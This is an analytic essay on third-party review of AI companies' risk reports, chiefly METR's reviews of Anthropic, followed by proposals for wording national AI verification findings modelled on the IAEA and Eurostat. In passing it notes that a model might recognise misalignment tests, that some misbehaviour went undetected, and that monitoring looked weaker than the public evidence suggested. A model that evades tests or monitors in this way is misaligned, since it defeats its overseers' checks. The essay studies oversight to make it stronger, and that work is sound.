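METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's public report by four criteria: what they covered, whether the stated reasons were good, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and mostly hid details of training. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. METR found the redactions reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden evidence about the differences between models, and Anthropic did so.

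METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its own report. Anthropic had the right to check the review before publication and changed nothing.

### From agreement to doubt

In March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its Claude Opus 4.6 report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again discussed the redactions and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. The model might have recognised the tests for misalignment, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been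 using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR published separate reviews of the original risk report and a revised version and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This was good practice, because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes during the review and readers would not know how reliable its first draft had been.

In May, METR reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February risk report, about whether AI could automate research. Anthropic shared more non-public material, and METR also drew on what it had learned in an earlier review. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably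 have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, still found the support inadequate.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report's misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor wording changes and clarifications after feedback from the company.

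The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, whereas in 2025 METR had found that the hidden material would add little for the public.

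The change may have occurred because Anthropic's models had become more capable, so an argument that was good enough for Claude Opus 4 might not be good enough for a later model. The October reviewers also had less opportunity to ask questions than METR's first team. The change therefore does not prove that Anthropic had become more careless. But if limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, the case for its safety will weaken with each more capable model unless the safeguards improve.

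In November, after gaining wider access, METR published two more documents. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on redacted material.

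Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what readers had missed. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but only readers of the private version could know how close the estimate was to two.

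### Can a reviewer check the company that invited it?

Anthropic chose METR and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team's six members have company computers and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the legal forum Just Security, questioned whether the approach would create meaningful oversight.

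Gyges (2026) argues in a polemical post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government, while Anthropic can send METR away. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through another organisation to a donor whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, but concedes having no proof that the donor intended the money for METR.

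METR's increasingly critical reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. But METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk every time, even when it found the company's evidence inadequate. The risk may have been low, but a reviewer that feared losing access might have written the same reviews, so they can't establish whether METR is too friendly.

The small number of reviewers is a simpler problem. Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can follow up on particular claims, but they can't watch every system that a safeguard is supposed to protect.

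Anthropic also writes the case that METR reviews. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Reviewers can criticise the argument for this claim, but Anthropic doesn't say what evidence would disprove it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, thinks companies' safety claims are generally too imprecise to verify. Cotra would prefer outside investigators to choose their own questions, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Publishing it would also let other scientists judge the investigators.

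Anthropic replies that some of the evidence would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators have to see it in confidence and publish their reasoning. Both positions are defensible, but the November redactions show how much they conflict. According to Brinsa, METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The company can also refuse a reviewer's requests. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could do so during METR's November assessment, although it gave METR more access than METR expected. Terms can also differ between reviews. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text. Setting the terms in advance would make reviewers less dependent on the company, because they could criticise it without having to negotiate with it again.

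### Whether companies act on the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, examines what happened after outsiders reported problems. The study covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, which contain 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a safety hazard, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

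The researchers found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure overstates how often companies did nothing. A company counted as responding only if it announced a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed the flaw would be counted with those that ignored it. Some companies may have good reason to keep quiet, since announcing a fix can draw attention to the original flaw.

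Confidential review would make this harder to measure, because the public might not know about the finding or the repair. The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport. An AI agreement could give the developer 30 days to tell the reviewers whether it accepts a finding and what it will change. The reviewers would then attack the repaired safeguard themselves. The public could learn how many findings remained open without learning what they were.

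### When a state stands between them

A national review would put a ministry between the reviewers and the developer. This could partly solve the problem of refusals, because a government can pass a law requiring developers to open their records, and the developer could no longer dismiss a reviewer on its own. The ministry could also order a repair. But it would have its own reasons to want a favourable finding, and under a voluntary agreement it could still refuse reviewers' requests on the developer's behalf.

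If every question went through officials, it would take longer to reach the people who know the answer, and officials might reword it or answer it themselves from an old document. METR found the mistake about training by asking Anthropic for details, and could talk to the company's staff in a shared chat channel. The review team should be able to question the developer's engineers directly, with the ministry receiving a copy.

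Interviews would be harder too. An Anthropic employee who contradicted the company's checklist in 2025 would have risked annoying their employer. An engineer who contradicted a national report would also be telling foreign experts that the government was wrong. A private interview would help, but the government would probably want an official in the room if the engineer knew military secrets.

In March and May, METR also gained confidence from weeks or months of public use in which nothing dramatic had happened, which is evidence a national review team might lack. A military model, or one that a company used only internally, would have no record of public use. The reviewers would have to rely on logs and on their own attacks, and a government might not allow either for its most secret systems.

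The work would need many more people. A review body with 60 reviewers, as in the earlier example, could place teams of six at ten developers, but would then have nobody left to check training runs or test capabilities. It could instead send one team to a few developers chosen at random each year, without telling the others that they had not been chosen.

Anthropic volunteered for these reviews and corrected its report when METR found a problem. A government with something to hide might instead complete the same checklist with false answers, and reviewers who could not interview anyone or see the underlying records would be unlikely to notice.

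## Writing findings that others can rely on

A foreign minister who reads that a country's list of training runs is accurate cannot check the job logs. The reviewers therefore have to explain in the published finding what they looked at, how much of it they checked and what they could have missed, without revealing the secrets.

Reviewers can write two documents. A confidential record sets out the evidence for each finding and stays where the evidence is, for example in the developer's building. The published report gives each claim, the finding, the types of evidence behind it and the share of that evidence the team examined. The team also publishes a cryptographic commitment to the confidential record, so that a later team with access can confirm that nobody has rewritten it. Marking the conclusions that rest on secret evidence, as METR tries to do, helps readers see which others they can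 check themselves.

A third version, for governments only, would probably leak. The IAEA sent its member states a confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026, and the Associated Press described it the same day (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). A review body should assume that anything it sends to every member will also reach newspapers and AI companies.

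### A scale of five findings

The sample sentences below use the invented claims from the earlier examples.

| Finding | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Confirmed by the reviewers' own test | "In two separate weeks, the team used an administrator's account at each of the three developers and could not copy the dummy file of weights." |
| Consistent with the evidence seen | "The start dates of the four listed runs match the job logs and the data-centre owners' bills. The team did not repeat any of the training." |
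| Not checked | "The team did not look for training runs on computers abroad." |
| Access refused | "The government declined to show the team the test transcripts for one of the three models, so the team cannot say whether that model stayed below the 10-point limit." |
| Contradicted | "The list of training runs is incomplete. The team has shown the government its evidence in confidence." |

"Consistent with the evidence seen" is the easiest finding to abuse, because some evidence would look the same whether a claim was true or false. A data centre's electricity bill is consistent with a declared training run, but it may be just as consistent with a different run on the same chips. Reviewers should use this finding only if the evidence they saw would probably have revealed a false claim. Otherwise they should write "not checked" and mention the evidence they saw.

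A single claim may need several findings. For the rule that nobody can copy weights without a second person, the team could confirm that the rule stopped the team's testers, find that the logs are consistent with the rule being enforced all year, and leave one developer's backup system unchecked. Combining findings into an overall grade would be a mistake, because a report could receive nine confirmations on minor matters and one refusal on the country's largest training run, and an average would hide the refusal.

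A finding of "contradicted" should describe the error but not guess at the motive, which is much harder to prove.

### What a redaction statement should say

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, begins with a one-sentence redaction statement. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, it says there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". That is what readers most need to know. A national review needs a longer statement because both the government and the companies can ask for removals. For example:

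> The government asked the team to remove five passages, and developers asked it to remove two. All seven concern training runs. The team agreed with six of the requests and thought the seventh unnecessary. A reader who saw the missing passages would be slightly less confident in the finding on compute but would still reach it. The government will reconsider the removals in 2030.

The sentence about confidence is the most useful, and the hardest to get a government to accept. Without it, a government could remove all the evidence against its claim and leave the evidence for it.

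Even a careful statement can reveal a secret by implication. If the team writes every year that it "found no undeclared data centres", and then one year writes that it "found no undeclared civilian data centres", anyone who compares the reports will suspect that it found a military one. The stated reason for removing information can also reveal a secret. If the team removes one company's compute figure "for defence reasons", readers learn that the company probably does military work.

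A partial remedy is to use the same sentences and the same short list of reasons in every report, even those with no removals. The team could also give the draft to a colleague who has not seen the secret evidence, along with last year's report and a week of news, and ask them to guess what is missing. If they guess correctly, the team should rewrite the passage, but the new wording must still be true. If the team found an undeclared military site, it cannot go back to writing that it found none. It could write that it "makes no finding on undeclared data centres" if it also uses this sentence in ordinary cases, such as when it runs out of time.

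### The nuclear inspectors' two conclusions

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades working out how to word findings about things they might not have seen. According to NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), a history from an American non-profit, the IAEA's statement for 1986 covered all states together. In it, the agency concluded that nuclear material "under Agency safeguards" had remained in peaceful use or that it could otherwise account for the material. That phrase limited the conclusion to material the agency was inspecting, so a secret programme elsewhere would not have made the statement false.

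In 1991, after the Gulf War, the agency learned that Iraq had such a programme. Earlier inspections had missed it because the agency had no procedures for detecting a programme without obvious links to declared sites. In March 1995, its board reiterated that inspections should verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). Since 2003, the agency has grouped states in the yearly statement by the type of agreement they have and what it could conclude about them.

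The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* gives the wording for two conclusions about a state. The agency can draw the narrower one, that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", if it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material, or secretly produced or processed material at declared sites. To draw the broader one, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", the agency must also have finished looking for undeclared material and activities anywhere in the country and found no sign of them. Even the broader conclusion therefore means only that a thorough search found no signs, which does not prove that the country has no undeclared material or activities.

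The broader conclusion requires more access. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must tell the agency about its nuclear plans and its manufacture and trade of nuclear-related goods. Inspectors can also visit nuclear-related places beyond the declared facilities. The agency compares what it learns with its own research and with information from other governments and companies. NTI notes that reaching the first broader conclusion for a state can take between one and several years.

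Without the protocol, a state cannot get the broader conclusion, however well its declared sites do in inspections. The IAEA reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and a protocol in force in 2024. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them and only the narrower one for 61, because it was still looking for undeclared activities. It also drew the narrower conclusion for 31 states without a protocol. It drew no conclusion for 15 states, whose old agreements limited what it could check. In June 2026, the European Union (2026) also gave the number of states with the broader conclusion as 75, with 63 still waiting.

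The agency draws a still weaker conclusion about the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI. Both are nuclear-weapon states with voluntary agreements, so the agency reports only on nuclear material in "selected facilities". An AI agreement that copied this arrangement would produce clean findings only about the data centres each government had offered for review.

For AI, the two conclusions might read:

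> The team found no errors in the entries for the four listed training runs.

> The team looked for unlisted training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and found no indication of any.

To write the second sentence, reviewers would need chip sales and customs records, data from electricity companies, private interviews with engineers, and the right to visit data centres not listed in the report. A team without that access should write only the first sentence, even if nothing looked suspicious.

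The second kind of finding also involves more judgment, which governments may distrust. In 2012 several states complained that the IAEA's approach of assessing each country as a whole could lead to subjective and politically motivated conclusions. The agency's members debated this for two years. An AI review team could reduce this distrust by listing the types of evidence it checked for unlisted runs, including the types that revealed none.

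### What a clean finding is worth

Suppose 20 of every 100 national reports are false, and reviewers wrongly object to 5% of the accurate ones. If they catch 60% of the false reports, they catch 12 and miss 8. Of the 80 accurate reports, 4 get a false alarm and 76 get a clean finding. The chance that a report with a clean finding is false is therefore:

8 ÷ (8 + 76) ≈ 9.5%

The review has cut the chance that a report with a clean finding is false roughly in half, from 20%. If the reviewers catch only 10% of false reports, they miss 18 of the 20, and the chance is 18 ÷ (18 + 76), or about 19%, so a clean finding adds almost no assurance.

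| Share of false reports that reviewers catch | Chance that a report with a clean finding is false | Chance that a report with an adverse finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 96% | 1% | 83% |

A government needs a chance to reply to adverse findings. As the last column shows, most of these findings are mistakes when reviewers catch few false reports.

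One team could belong in two rows. It might catch 60% of the reports that contain a wrong compute figure but only 10% of those that omit a training run, because it has logs for the runs a report lists but little evidence about any others. Readers should therefore give its clean finding on accuracy much more weight than its clean finding on completeness.

Nobody knows what share of false AI reports reviewers would catch. Cooperative governments could help measure it by writing practice reports with planted false entries. If a team found the false entry in 12 of 20 such reports, the best estimate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Using the same assumptions as before, the chance that a report with a clean finding was false would then be between about 5% and 14%. These estimates may be too optimistic, because officials planting errors for an exercise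 would probably hide them less carefully than officials protecting a real secret.

### When readers take a finding for more than it is

A clean finding from a weak review can do more harm than no review. Suppose 20% of national reports are false and reviewers catch only 10% of the false ones. If 50 governments receive clean findings, about ten of their reports are still false. Without a review, other governments would assume a 20% risk that each report was false and keep looking for hidden training runs. If they instead believe that a clean finding is 99% reliable, they may stop looking, or relax their own preparations because they think a rival is keeping its pledge.

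The government under review has a strong incentive to make a limited finding sound broader. A minister could truthfully announce that "international experts found no errors" without mentioning that the experts did not look for unlisted runs. The team can make such omissions harder by putting the limit in the same sentence as the finding: "The team found no errors in the four listed runs and did not look for others." The review body could also publish a short summary of each report for journalists to quote, and publicly correct any minister who misquotes it.

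### Replies, second teams and dissent

Before publishing an adverse finding, the team should send it to the government with the evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision of 29 June 2012 on investigations and fines* (2012), which covers investigations of manipulated budget statistics, gives a country at least four weeks to comment on preliminary findings and requires the public report to include its comments. If a government replies to an AI review that a classified document explains a missing run, the team should state next to the reply whether it has seen the document and whether it agrees with the explanation.

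If the reply changes the team's mind, the team should publish both the original and corrected findings, with an appendix on the differences, as METR did in May 2026.

If the reply does not settle the matter, either side could ask for a second team. If two teams each catch 60% of false reports and their mistakes are independent, two clean findings reduce the chance that the report is false to about 4%. But if the first team missed an unlisted run because the logs were forged, a second team reading the same logs will probably miss it too. The second team should therefore look for different evidence where it can, such as a cloud provider's bills. Similarly, the IAEA can have chemical samples analysed by a network of national laboratories as well as its own, which NTI describes as protection against biased analysis.

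Members of one team may also disagree. If they must all agree on the wording, they may settle for something vague, such as "some questions remain about the training runs". It would be better to publish the majority's finding alongside a signed dissent that identifies the disputed claim and type of evidence. Other governments will notice if an American and a Chinese reviewer split along national lines, but a vague compromise would hide the split. A dissent should go through the same check for secrets as the rest of the report, but the government should not be able to remove it.

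### Eurostat's follow-up powers

Some questions will still be open when the team publishes. In October 2026, Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026) included a reservation about Bulgaria's 2025 figures. Eurostat explained that it needed more data and was discussing how to record some operations of the national road agency, which Bulgaria counted as 0.6% of GDP in its deficit. It did not accuse anyone of lying. Six months earlier, Eurostat had no reservations about any member's figures, so readers could see that the doubt was new. An AI review team could publish a similar reservation about a compute figure, stating the amount in doubt and which records would resolve it.

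Eurostat can also go and look. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 679/2010* (2010), adopted after Greece had misreported its deficits, provides for two kinds of visit. Every member gets regular "dialogue visits" to discuss its data and methods. If there are significant risks or problems, Eurostat can make a "methodological visit", with the right to see the accounts of every government body. Signs of such problems include:

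- frequent, large revisions without a clear explanation
- a failure to send requested information on time, also without a clear explanation
- a change of sources or methods that the country makes alone and does not explain
- a dispute over method that has led to reservations in two successive reports.

Outside experts who join these visits must promise confidentiality before they see secret records. If the Commission finds serious signs that a country has manipulated its figures, deliberately or through serious negligence, it can open a formal investigation. Its officials can then enter offices, copy records and temporarily seal them, and interview anyone who agrees to talk. The Commission normally has ten months to report and can recommend a fine.

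The list of warning signs would transfer well to AI, where they could include a developer repeatedly revising its compute figures or a ministry changing what it counts as a training run. The power to enter offices would be much harder to transfer. EU members accept it as part of a legal union with its own courts, while members of a voluntary AI agreement could leave. They might accept compulsory inspections of a ministry's records more readily than inspections of a developer's data centre. Ten months would also be too long to wait for findings about AI models.

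### Recording a refusal

The nuclear inspectors recently had to report on Iran without access to most of its nuclear facilities. Iran has declared 22, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, explains that inspectors had access only to those at the Bushehr power plant during the reporting period. The report lists five things the agency "cannot verify", including the size of Iran's uranium stockpile and whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium. It gives the agency's last estimate of the most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, and notes that the agency had verified 432.9 kg of this. It also gives the dates of the agency's requests and Iran's replies.

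The IAEA does not conclude from the refusals that Iran has diverted the uranium. But according to an older agency guide, if the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted nothing, its board informs the UN Security Council, just as it would if it suspected non-compliance. A state therefore cannot avoid scrutiny by leaving inspectors with nothing to report.

Some of Iran's reasons are genuine. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. That month, before the new attacks, Iran told the agency that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". In November it cited further American threats, according to Liechtenstein, and an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. It also asked for assurances that nobody would disclose or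 misuse what inspectors learned. The agency insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances, but it has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has suggested a gradual return.

Part of the gap arose because the agency stopped its own work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. A good record separates such periods from those caused by the government's refusal.

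A government could also have good reasons to refuse reviewers of its AI report. A data centre may be a military target, a developer may hold secrets that belong to a foreign customer, or the reviewers may ask for far more than the claim requires. The government may suspect that a reviewer is a spy, which is a reasonable fear after UNSCOM. If it does not intend to open its military models to review, it should say so when it makes its pledge. The claim would then cover only civilian models, and other governments could decide whether that was enough.

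For a refusal during a review, the published record might read:

> On 3 March the team asked to read the job logs of one data centre. The government refused on 10 March, citing defence. The team proposed using a program that would report only whether any job exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government refused this too. The team cannot say whether the list of training runs is complete.

The record shows that the team offered a program that would have let the government keep its logs secret and still receive a finding. This makes the second refusal harder to excuse than the first. The record includes neither the data centre's identity nor any accusation that the government is hiding something.

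A government that refuses a check should also face consequences. The review body could list on the first page of its report the claims it was not allowed to check, and let an earlier clean finding lapse if the government will not allow a new check. Otherwise a government could pass one review and refuse every later one. A refusal without an adequate explanation could also lead to a follow-up visit, as under Eurostat's rules.

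If the reason for a refusal is temporary, such as a war, the government could file a cryptographic commitment to the withheld logs and agree to open them by a set date. The claim would stay unconfirmed until then. If the government refused again on that date, the record would show that it had broken its promise.
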